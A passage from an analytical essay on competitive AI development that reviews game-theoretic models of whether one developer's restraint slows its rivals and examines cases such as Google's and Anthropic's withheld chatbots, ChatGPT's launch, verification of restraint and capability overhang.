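Gan then lets one developer cut its research while the other two make their best responses. If it cuts its share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if one developer does this | Risk if all three do | Part of the full reduction that one achieves |
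|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

A fall of 18 percentage points would still be an enormous achievement for one company, and only about four of those points come from its rivals slowing down. Each developer contributes a third of the hazard in this model, so the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the other two had stayed at 50%.

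Rivals slow down mainly because their chances of winning improve. Once one of the three competitors has almost dropped out, each of the others has nearly an even chance of the prize instead of one in three. Each therefore has more to lose in a catastrophe, and another month's lead is worth less by comparison. The value of a month at which a rival accepts delay drops from 8.3% to about 7.5%, which is enough to reduce its research share to 35%. One developer's restraint also makes everyone more likely to survive, but this has little effect on rivals' decisions because it doesn't change how much danger a rival adds by going faster.

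### When rivals speed up instead

A rival can also speed up because its odds of winning have improved. A lead adds most to a developer's chance of winning when that chance is near one half. If one of five evenly matched developers drops out, each remaining developer's chance rises from a fifth to a quarter, so a month's lead adds more to that chance than before.

Gan works out which effect is stronger when the restraint is small. Let N be the number of developers, Π the value of the prize, and B the value that each developer keeps even if it doesn't win. Rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With two developers, the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. For rivals to slow down when there are three developers, the prize must be worth more than three times B. The threshold rises to eight times B with four developers and 15 times with five.

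How rivals respond therefore depends a good deal on who counts as a competitor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make three, and adding Meta and xAI makes five. Gan's main example has three developers and a prize worth exactly three times B, which puts it on the boundary, where rivals don't respond to a very small cut by one developer. They slow down in the table only because the cuts there are large.

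Rivals might also speed up if the restrained developer discovers something useful about safety and shares it. Gan doesn't model this sharing, but does calculate the effect of making safety research 25% more productive for everyone. If nobody changed speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But because going fast is less dangerous, the three developers raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Their speeding up cancels about a quarter of the safety gain, so sharing safety research looks worthwhile even with competitors who respond by going faster.

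### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 75% risk, the 18-month takeoff and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed most of the rest. Gan also chose κ so that racing developers would put exactly 50% of their computing power into research. We can therefore use the model to estimate how strong competition would have to be to explain developers going that fast despite that much danger, but not to determine whether competition really is that strong.

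When the danger is lower, less competition is enough to produce the assumed research share. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a racing developer requires a 1.7% reduction in hazard to accept a month of delay, about seven times what a common rule would require. The gap in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Below a full-speed risk of about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed research share, because developers would want to go faster than that share implies even without a prize.

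This is a serious limitation, since Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those researchers weren't asked about a takeoff this fast, for which Gan reasonably expects a higher figure. Even so, the estimate that a lone developer achieves 27% of the possible reduction comes from the most pessimistic case. The direction of the result is easier to believe than the figure, because a company that slows alone takes on all the disadvantage of falling behind and makes only its own programme safer.

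### A convincing promise to go slower

The economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about what one company can do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. As more firms join, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good.

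According to Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda reasons that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". But the school also reports that if one company can convincingly commit to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off.

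Dziuda's explanation suggests why such a commitment could work. A firm that expects a reckless rival to win gains little by holding back, because it may be destroyed anyway. If it expects the rival to be careful, it has less to fear from coming second and less reason to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, only the winner's precautions matter, which is why a leader committed to complete safety could reduce the danger so much.

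Rivals in Gan's model have no such reason to relax. Every developer's programme adds its own danger, whoever wins, so one company's caution doesn't make it safer to lose to that company. Gan also holds safety spending constant, whereas a firm in the Chicago model that gives up speed has more to spend on safety. Anthropic's six-week training delay was closer to the Chicago model, because the company also moved staff to projects that included alignment. A company that only sold more of its existing product while it waited would be closer to Gan's.

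The two models conflict less than they first appear to. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down slightly when one of three developers cuts its research deeply. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that commitments can help "in some environments". Both results require rivals to believe the promise.

A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), by one of the Chicago model's co-authors, reached a much bleaker conclusion from a different assumption about danger. In its model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and a catastrophe follows if any of them loosens the restrictions past some unknown point. The least careful developer therefore determines the risk alone. A more careful developer reduces its own chance of winning without protecting anyone, so its best response is to loosen its restrictions until they match those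 of the most reckless developer.

In Polborn's model, a company that dropped out of a three-way race could also make the remaining two more dangerous. When developers fear a catastrophe more than they value winning, two of them behave more recklessly than three, because a small advantage is more likely to decide a contest between two. By contrast, Gan and the Chicago economists find that having fewer competitors slows the race.

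Each assumption suits a different danger. Polborn's is the most realistic if the danger is criminals using whichever model has the weakest safeguards, and in that case a careful company can't expect its rivals to behave better in response. Gan's is better suited to accidents that could happen at any company building a dangerous system. The Chicago and Armstrong models make the most sense if the first company to succeed controls what happens next, because its precautions then matter far more than anyone else's.

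### When stopping depends on the other side stopping

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a true prisoner's dilemma played once, one side's restraint never gives the other a reason to slow down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports this pessimism with a model of when to deploy a dangerous AI. A catastrophe would hurt all the players, so the risk appears in everyone's payoffs and cancels out of the decision about timing. Making the catastrophe worse therefore deters nobody. This result depends on how the model treats danger. In Gan's model the risk doesn't cancel out, because a developer that slows down lowers the total risk even if its rivals carry on.

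*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of competition between countries. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. If that is right, holding back should make the opponent somewhat less likely to race.

Whether rivals also slow down may depend on how dangerous the technology is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve a technology until each decides to stop for good, where the risk comes from whichever firm is further ahead. When the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, a firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. One firm's decision to stop can then lead the other to stop, but each would rather stop second, especially if its rival would be slow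 to notice that it had stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. Nobody expected that condition to be met soon, so both could say yes without having to act on it. Their answers are weak evidence of what either company would do if a rival stopped.

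A firm that stops for good takes a much bigger risk than one that can start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can pause and resume whenever they like. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what that knowledge can handle. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

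Suppose both firms are exactly at the safe limit. Moving only as fast as safety allows is worth more to them than racing forever if the monthly hazard from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the top speed of development. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If racing together raises both firms' profits by 5% a month, and safety advances at 60% of top speed, the hazard must be at least 0.4 × 5%, or 2% a month.

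Fudenberg and Koh find that at low hazard, racing is stable and lasting joint restraint isn't. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing (going slowly enough for safety to keep up) can be stable. Each firm's choice then depends on what it expects of the other, so a visible act of restraint might matter a great deal. At high hazard, pacing remains stable but racing doesn't.

Under the pacing strategy, the leader goes a certain distance past the safe limit and then pauses, while the follower continues at full speed until it catches up. Only then might both hold back. So if a rival carries on after the leader pauses, that doesn't prove the restraint has failed. A better test is whether the rival stops once it has caught up.

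OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.5 loosely resembles this pattern, although it concerns release rather than development. Once GPT-5.5 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at hacking, OpenAI restricted access to it, as Anthropic had done with Mythos. But OpenAI had its own reasons to avoid helping criminals, and it might well have imposed the same limits if Anthropic had not gone first.

### Why a company might wait to release

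All of these models except *Strategic Preemption* are mainly about how fast or how carefully companies develop AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) is about when to release a system that already exists, which is closer to the question Google faced. In its model, two firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe. Either can release it now or test it privately and decide later. A release reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one.

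The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. Its users' questions and corrections help it improve the product, and those users may find it troublesome to switch later. This advantage can lead a firm to release too early. Suppose a firm expects to lose $10 million by launching today because its chatbot may cause harm. If its product and its rival's both prove safe, being first will be worth $20 million. If the chance of that is 60%, the expected gain from launching is $12 million, which is worth the loss. If the chance is 40%, the expected gain is only $8 million, and the firm does better to wait.

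A firm may also wait to let its rival make the mistakes. If the two products rely on similar technology, the rival's launch shows the waiting firm whether its own product is likely to be safe. Choi and colleagues find that this can lead to too little early release, because each firm hopes the other will go first. For a given first-mover advantage, firms rush when the risk that the product is unsafe is fairly low. When the risk is higher, they wait for each other. When it is higher still, neither should release early, and neither does.

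In the case between rushing and waiting, each firm's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. Both would hold back if each expected the other to, but both release if each fears being left behind. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". It is the release-timing version of the problem in *Racing to Ruin*, with the important difference that a firm can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, though it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

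### Which pattern Google fits

Before ChatGPT, Google seemed to prefer testing its chatbots privately, and its leaders had learned from Microsoft's trouble with Tay. But there is little sign that Google was waiting for a rival to test the market first. It already dominated search, so it may have seen little advantage in being first.

After ChatGPT came out, Google had two reasons to release its own chatbot. First, millions of people were willing to use a chatbot that made things up, and OpenAI survived the embarrassment. This gave Google evidence about a risk it had worried about for years. Second, OpenAI was gaining the users and attention that Choi and colleagues say reward whoever is first.

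The speed of Google's response suggests that it acted more from fear of missing out than from a wish to learn from ChatGPT's mistakes. A company that mainly wanted to learn would have had reason to watch for longer than 68 days, and no reason to declare a "code red". Still, seeing how the public received ChatGPT probably helped, because it is easier to release a flawed product when the public has just forgiven a competitor for the same flaws.

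Nothing in the record shows that OpenAI sped up or slowed down because Google was holding back. In Choi and colleagues' terms, Google's absence gave OpenAI two reasons to launch. OpenAI could still be first to market, and waiting would not let it learn from a Google launch. But there was also no Google product to make OpenAI fear being left behind. OpenAI released ChatGPT quietly as a "research preview", which doesn't suggest that it was rushing to exploit an opening.

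Gan's figures can't fill this gap in the evidence. In Gan's model, a developer restrains itself by cutting capability research, whereas Google withheld a product while continuing its research. The model also leaves customer revenue out of the developers' payoffs, and Google gave up customers. The table therefore doesn't show that Google's restraint should have made OpenAI cut its research by some fraction.

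Google's openness complicates the comparison further. Gan finds that if every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Google published a great deal, but on its own and often after a delay, so its rivals could use its findings without sharing their own.

The chatbots of 2022 also did not threaten the survival of the companies that made them, and Fudenberg and Koh expect a firm in that situation to continue regardless of what its rival does. Google's competitors had little safety reason to copy its caution, even if they noticed it. Their failure to copy it is therefore poor evidence of how they would respond to a company that stopped because it believed its next model could be catastrophic.

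## Whether rivals can see the restraint and believe it

A company can respond to a rival's restraint only if it knows about it. Most models of these responses assume that each firm can see what the others are doing, but real companies have to infer this from papers, product launches and gossip. Before a company slows down in return, it has to believe that its rival could release something, has chosen not to, and will keep to that choice.

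Google's papers and demonstrations gave outsiders good evidence of its ability, but the company never said what would have to change before a release. Outsiders could have attributed the delay to fear of embarrassment, the slowness of a big company or preparations for a launch. An upcoming launch was a reasonable guess after Google began admitting people to AI Test Kitchen in August 2022. A competitor that held back to match Google's caution would have risked falling behind Google.

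### The Claude that Anthropic kept private

Anthropic held back its first chatbot without telling anyone. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time magazine, reports that the company finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Amodei knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous, but he chose to continue internal safety tests because he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. According to NDTV, he gave much the same explanation on a podcast in February 2026, saying he had feared "an arms race" that would leave too little time to build such systems safely.

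This is a clearer safety motive than anyone has established for Google, although the evidence for it is largely Amodei's own account. He also had something to gain from that account, because Perrigo writes that many people concerned with AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money.

OpenAI heard about the chatbot anyway. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that rumours of it had led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT within weeks. They had interviewed ten current and former OpenAI employees, according to *The Saga at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press' interview with Hao. A June 2026 Reuters report, republished by Inside Retail, adds detail from four people familiar with the matter. OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. When the rumours reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022,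 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of the four recalled the new instruction as "we got to ship this in two weeks", a hurry hidden by ChatGPT's modest label of "research preview".

The evidence for this account is fairly good but not conclusive. Two news organisations published the same basic story more than two years apart, with specific dates. But their sources are anonymous, the four people who spoke to Reuters may be among The Atlantic's ten, and neither account is based on a published message from Altman. A later Atlantic article, *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, repeats that Altman wanted to beat competitors, but it adds little confirmation because it comes from the same magazine. It also reports that he wanted to see how people would use the tool.

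The reporting is much stronger evidence that Anthropic affected when ChatGPT launched than that it caused ChatGPT to exist. According to Reuters, some OpenAI employees were already building a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. Without the rumours, OpenAI would very likely still have launched a chatbot, but later.

If Anthropic had released Claude at the end of August 2022, the public would have had it three months before ChatGPT. That fits Amodei's estimate that "probably the world gained a few months". But if OpenAI had not heard the rumours and had kept to March, the public would have waited another three and a half months. On these dates, the rumours took away about as much time as the restraint had gained. March was only a possible date, and OpenAI might have missed or moved it for some other reason. Still, the case makes it plausible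 that a developer can hold back a system and speed up a rival at the same time.

OpenAI apparently learned that Anthropic had a chatbot but not that Anthropic had decided against launching it. Employees and testers talk about an impressive program, so news of what it can do spreads easily. A decision to wait is less interesting to talk about and harder to confirm.

Anthropic lost a lot by holding back. Amodei thinks it probably gave up the lead in consumer AI, and Reuters says the company took about three years to catch up with OpenAI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in a 2023 report that actions can reveal intentions when they require a sacrifice. But a sacrifice can persuade only people who know about it. The AI safety community came to admire Anthropic's decision after ChatGPT was out, too late to influence OpenAI's launch.

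### The prisoner's dilemma

Amodei has compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma. He told Perrigo that he doesn't want to be in "this impossible prisoner's dilemma" and hopes to change the industry so that companies gain by acting responsibly.

The prisoner's dilemma describes Anthropic's loss well but fits OpenAI's reported behaviour less well. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, neither side needs to know what the other will do, because racing is the better choice either way. But OpenAI seems to have cared a great deal about what Anthropic would do. It had considered waiting until March, then rushed to launch in November once it believed that Anthropic might go first. If fear of coming second decided the date, reliable news that Anthropic had no plan to launch might have kept OpenAI to a slower schedule, though it probably would not have prevented the launch altogether.

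OpenAI might not have believed such news, either. Amodei and six senior colleagues had resigned from OpenAI in late 2020, and a person who spoke with him that year told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted Altman. A company planning a surprise launch would also have reason to tell its competitor that it had no such plan.

### Racing in secret

Secrecy also makes it easier to cheat on joint restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh first assume that two firms always see each other's progress. They then assume instead that each firm keeps a new model internal for L months before deploying it, and that its rival learns how capable the model is only at deployment. A firm that has been pacing can therefore race for L months before its rival notices and starts racing too. This gives it a lead of L × (1 − g) months of full-speed work, where g is the speed of safety progress as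 a fraction of top speed.

Their formula shows how long this delay can be before cheating becomes profitable. In the earlier example, safety advances at 60% of top speed and racing together raises both firms' profits by 5% a month. Suppose that this 5% is a 10% gain from a firm's own progress minus a 5% loss from its rival's, that firms discount future profits by 6% a month, and that the hazard is 2.5% a month whenever deployed AI is past the safe limit.

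Pacing forever is then worth 33.3 months of current profits to each firm. Secretly racing is worth 66.7 − 38.1e^(−0.015L) months of current profits, where L is the number of months before the rival notices. That comes to 28.6 if the rival notices at once, which is less than pacing is worth. The two are equal when L is about nine months, and with any longer delay each firm earns more by cheating.

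| Monthly hazard past the safe limit | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Pacing cannot last |
| 2.2% | 3 months |
| 2.5% | 9 months |
| 3% | 20 months |
| 4% or more | Any delay |

Delays of this size are realistic. Perrigo says Claude finished training in summer 2022, about seven months before Anthropic released it in March 2023. Reuters dates the first version to early 2022, which would make the delay about a year. Openness makes the most difference in the cases between the table's extremes.

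In this version of the model, AI creates neither profit nor danger until the company deploys it. The model therefore omits the risk that a company could lose control of a system during internal testing. That risk would make secret racing more dangerous for everyone, but probably also less tempting for the company doing it.

### Waiting for proof that a rival has stopped

Even when a firm really has stopped, its rival may not find out for some time. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models this delay as random. Until the news arrives, the rival can't tell whether the firm has stopped. Meanwhile, the firm that stopped loses profits to its rival and remains exposed to the danger the rival creates. If news takes too long on average, a firm is never better off stopping first, and both may race until disaster.

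In their numerical example, if we take its time unit to be a year, racing carries about a 63% chance of disaster within a year. A firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25%, and the discount rate is 10%. Because racing is so dangerous, firms that are sure of each other's good sense can tolerate a very long delay in learning that a rival has stopped. Endless racing can sustain itself only if that news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average.

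Doubt about the rival makes the delay in learning that it has stopped matter much more. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, two rational firms can still stop together on a date they both expect, because waiting for proof would mean continuing a dangerous race for too long. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each firm does better to wait for proof, so neither stops. If it takes less than about seven months, a firm can stop first, since a rational rival would soon find out and follow.

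A modest improvement in openness can therefore make things worse, because it encourages firms to demand proof of a rival's restraint while that proof still arrives too slowly. The exact figures depend on the technology being extremely dangerous, but the reason for the effect is more general. A company that expects to learn soon whether its competitor has stopped has less reason to stop on trust.

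### Whether the restraint will last

Even restraint that everyone can see may not last. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call a commitment credible if adversaries believe the country will uphold it. One obstacle is that leaders may be replaced or change their minds. Another is that a penalty for breaking the commitment may look large now but trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger.

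Both obstacles apply to companies. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, spoke briefly with Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic under Amodei's leadership, and reinstated Altman within days. A competitor relying on Altman's personal word would have had reason to worry that week that it would no longer hold. The reward for breaking a promise also grows as AI improves, because each new model is worth more than the last.

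An unwritten promise of restraint is hard for rivals to rely on, as a dispute over Anthropic's early assurances shows. In the online discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call*, one participant summarised claims that Amodei had told the investor Dustin Moskovitz that Anthropic wouldn't "meaningfully advance the frontier". Senior staff had reportedly given others a similar impression in private, though nobody had quotations. Anthropic then released Claude 3 in March 2024, which Perrigo describes as the most capable public model by some measures. Participants disagreed about whether Anthropic had promised anything and whether Claude 3 advanced the frontier enough to break such a promise. If even interested supporters couldn't agree on what Anthropic had promised, competitors had no good reason to slow down because of it.

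### Warnings that look like tactics

A company that discovers a danger might try to persuade its rivals to slow down by sharing the evidence. But a company that wanted to get ahead would also like its rivals to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, models two AI developers, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

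The rival might ignore a warning if it thinks the other company often gives false ones. Suppose the rival initially puts the chance of an imminent danger at 10% and expects the company always to warn of a real danger. If it thinks the company would also give a warning half the time when there was no danger, a warning raises its estimate only to 18%. If it thinks the company would do so only a tenth of the time, the estimate rises to 53%. The company's reputation therefore affects how much the rival responds to a warning, even if the evidence is the same.

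This suspicion is common. Perrigo reports that some critics dismiss Anthropic's calls for regulation as an attempt to protect large AI companies from competition, which Amodei denies. The conference paper finds that a company can destroy trust in shared evidence by disclosing only what makes a danger look severe. It also describes a trap in which developers refuse to act until the evidence is overwhelming because they fear losing their place in the race, so even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action.

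According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. A company far ahead of the field is therefore harder to believe, because its competitors may have no comparable model on which to repeat the test. A rival that could repeat it would also be close enough to overtake the company.

### When knowing more is dangerous

Learning how capable a rival is can make a race more reckless. Armstrong and colleagues model a race between two teams at full enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If nobody knows how capable either team is, the chance of disaster is 50%. If everybody knows, the winner's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%.

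Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, question the assumption that the slightly better team always wins. They let luck play a part, vary how decisive a small advantage is, and compare races in which each competitor knows only its own capability with races in which everyone's capability is public. Public knowledge leads competitors that are far apart in capability to compete less, but leads close competitors to cut corners on safety. It raises the risk when a small lead almost guarantees victory, because the corner-cutting then matters more, but generally makes the race safer when the result is less predictable.

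Uncertainty about a rival's progress is also dangerous. According to Emery and colleagues, the American government chose speed over safety in building the first nuclear bomb partly because it was unsure how far Germany had progressed. A company that overestimates its rival may likewise rush unnecessarily.

The race to launch a chatbot in 2022 looks more like the case in which their model favors keeping quiet. OpenAI found out that a competitor was close, and being first proved very valuable. But the model covers only knowledge of capability. OpenAI might have reacted differently if it had learned at the same time that Anthropic had a chatbot and had decided to wait.

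### Making restraint visible

The easiest way to make restraint visible is to publish the conditions for ending it. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says the company might prefer slower AI progress but has to prepare for the outcomes it expects. Competitors can't predict much about Anthropic's behavior from that preference. Anthropic's later Responsible Scaling Policy is more useful to them because, as Perrigo describes it, the company pledges not to release models above certain capability levels until its safety measures are strong enough. If Google had published a test that LaMDA had to pass, competitors could have told whether Google was waiting to meet a standard or hadn't decided what to do.

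CSET calls this kind of public commitment "tying hands", since a company that breaks it will damage its reputation. But the company itself usually judges whether it has met the conditions, and it can rewrite them. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that such voluntary processes "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

Outside evaluators can check some of what rivals must take on trust when a company only publishes a condition. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an "embedded evaluator" such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to follow research inside a company and reveal progress before deployment. In their model this would shorten the delay L, ideally to zero. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require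 narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with four evaluators that let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. A report published months late may still improve safety inside the company, but rivals wait almost as long as before to learn of the company's progress.

Limits on computing power have the advantage of being measurable. CSET suggests tools that account for the use of chips in data centres, along with continuing verification, as commitments whose costs recur. But counting a company's chips would not be enough. In Gan's model, a restrained developer keeps all its chips and moves them from research to serving customers, so its data centres might look much the same from outside. Competitors also could not easily have noticed Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining if Amodei hadn't announced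 it. A useful limit would have to cover what the chips are doing, such as the size of the largest training run, and an inspector would need access to the records.

Rivals can also learn from this openness what is possible. A competitor that knows a method has worked will look harder for it, even without technical details. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* notes that when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a 244-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. This explained the restraint, but it also showed every competitor that such a model could exist. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came so soon afterwards that OpenAI had probably done most of the work already. The announcement may have influenced Zhipu more, which released GLM-5.3 five months later, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

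A company gives away less by disclosing its restraint than by disclosing its technology. An evaluator could confirm that a company had paused a training run, or had not yet met its release conditions, without publishing the model's test scores or the methods behind them. Some leakage is unavoidable. For example, Anthropic could not have announced in 2022 that it was holding back a chatbot without confirming that it had one. But OpenAI had already heard about the chatbot by mid-November. It would have learned little new about Anthropic's abilities from an announcement then, and might have lost its reason to hurry.

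## Whether withholding stored up capability and sharpened the race

While Google kept its chatbots private, it and other companies went on improving the technology behind them. When someone finally releases a chatbot, users, investors and competitors may react to several years of unseen progress at once. AI researchers use the term capability overhang for ability that nobody has yet put to use. If Google's wait created one, its restraint may have made the race after ChatGPT fiercer than an earlier, less impressive launch would have. The opposing view is that the release caused the race, and that an earlier launch by Google would have started it earlier.

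### Hidden models, idle money and undiscovered uses

An overhang can consist of finished models the public has not seen, money and computing power not yet spent on a method known to work, or undiscovered uses for models already on sale. Google's conduct affected some of these more than others.

Each chatbot that Google finished but didn't release added to the stock of hidden models. A hidden model can reach the public quickly, because training a neural network takes far more computation than running it. In the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, put the ratio in the millions and pointed out that a company can run thousands of copies of a finished model on the hardware that trained it. Google could answer ChatGPT in 68 days partly because it already had LaMDA.

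But LaMDA was probably not far ahead of what outsiders could already use. Thoppilan and colleagues report that training the largest version took about 3.6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23, and OpenAI had offered developers access to it since 2020. Google described a larger model, PaLM, in April 2022 but kept it from the public that year. PaLM took about eight times as much computing to train as GPT-3 and left a wider gap between what Google had and what outsiders could try.

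*Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), a blog post Andy Jones wrote the summer GPT-3 appeared, was about money that large companies could have spent on bigger language models but hadn't. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing power and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. A project 100 times larger than GPT-3 would have cost roughly $1 billion, about 2.5% of one such company's combined budget. Jones thought it could happen as soon as executives stopped treating language models as blue-sky research and started asking when they would make a profit.

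Google's refusal to launch a chatbot could have kept money idle only indirectly, by depriving executives and investors of a popular product that showed what language models were worth. Gwern explained the idle money more simply in 2020, saying that Google's AI groups didn't share OpenAI's belief that networks would keep becoming more capable as they grew much larger. Brin later admitted that Google underinvested, which fits this explanation. In 2022 Gwern observed that those groups had moved strongly towards larger models but seemed unable to ship products. By then Google was spending more of the idle money, so its stock of unreleased models was growing.

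Withholding probably mattered most for uses that had not yet been discovered, since discovering them requires users. In an interview with The Guardian, reported in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025), Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said the leading laboratories had systems like ChatGPT but held them back because of flaws such as invented facts. He said nobody, including OpenAI, fully understood how much value people would get from them despite these flaws. He took it as a lesson in being "a bit too close to your own technology".

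Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that OpenAI was lucky to see programmers using its models through GitHub, a website where they store and share code, because each new model may have improved more visibly at coding than at ordinary language. Google may have been missing that signal. Keeping models private can therefore leave the developer, as well as the public, unaware of how capable they have become.

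### The case for gradual release

The argument against withholding is that research keeps advancing where few people can see it. The public doesn't adapt, legislators don't act and investors keep their money elsewhere, because they are reacting to the last system they saw. When a release then reveals how far the technology has come, money, talent and political attention that would have arrived over several years arrive within months. Developers then have to make their most important safety decisions under the greatest pressure and with the least experience of real users.

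*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published about three months after ChatGPT came out, turns this reasoning into a policy. OpenAI wants to release successively more powerful systems and learn from each, because "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". People can then experience the benefits and drawbacks, and governments can write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI also notes that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, which makes it hard to plan for users' behaviour before release. It hopes to avoid leaving developers only one chance to get a dangerous system right.

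*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, restates the argument that researchers trying to control AI, and politicians trying to deal with unemployment or misinformation, will do better if they have actual systems to think about. OpenAI has kept to this position. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company learns from releasing systems step by step and that laboratory experiments are not enough.

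OpenAI's argument also involves computing power. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes a passage saying that many people at the company think the safest future is one in which AGI arrives soon but "takeoff", the move from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is slow. One reason is that less spare computing power would have built up by the time AGI arrives. If developers are already using most of the world's suitable chips when they reach AGI, they have to wait for factories to make more before they can scale it up much further, whereas if they reach it decades later, there may be enough spare chips to do so at once.

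The argument about spare chips is a reason to build AGI early, whereas the argument about public adjustment is a reason to release early. Google released late but kept building, so the second argument applies to its restraint and the first hardly does. The argument about chips also assumes that they accumulate at about the same rate whatever AI companies do. But a successful AI product creates demand for chips, and manufacturers build more factories to meet it. An early race may therefore leave the world with more computing power at the time of AGI than a late one would.

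OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in believing that releasing its products made the world safer. But it said that release could stop being the safer choice if its systems helped criminals, disrupted society or accelerated "an unsafe race", and that it would then change its plans significantly. It also said that the most advanced developers might eventually need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models.

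The outcome of Jones's forecast reveals a weakness in the argument. Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. Nine months later, a reader commented that nobody had announced anything close. Jones agreed, called the post "shrill", and said that persuading the people with the budgets was apparently much harder than expected. OpenAI had published a long paper about GPT-3, and developers were building products with it, so large companies could see what it could do. They still didn't rush to copy it, perhaps because they hadn't yet seen millions of customers.

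GPT-4 was nearly as large a project as predicted. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly 65 times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI finished the training in August 2022, two years after Jones's post and three months before it released ChatGPT.

### The case that the release caused the race

Hassabis told The Guardian that he would have liked to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and apply it to problems such as curing cancer. Abram read this back to him in 2026 in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*. Hassabis said he had wanted the best scientists to work together on the last stages of AGI, as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and to make sure they understood each step. AGI might then have arrived a decade or two later, he said, but the public would meanwhile have benefited from specialised systems such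 as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

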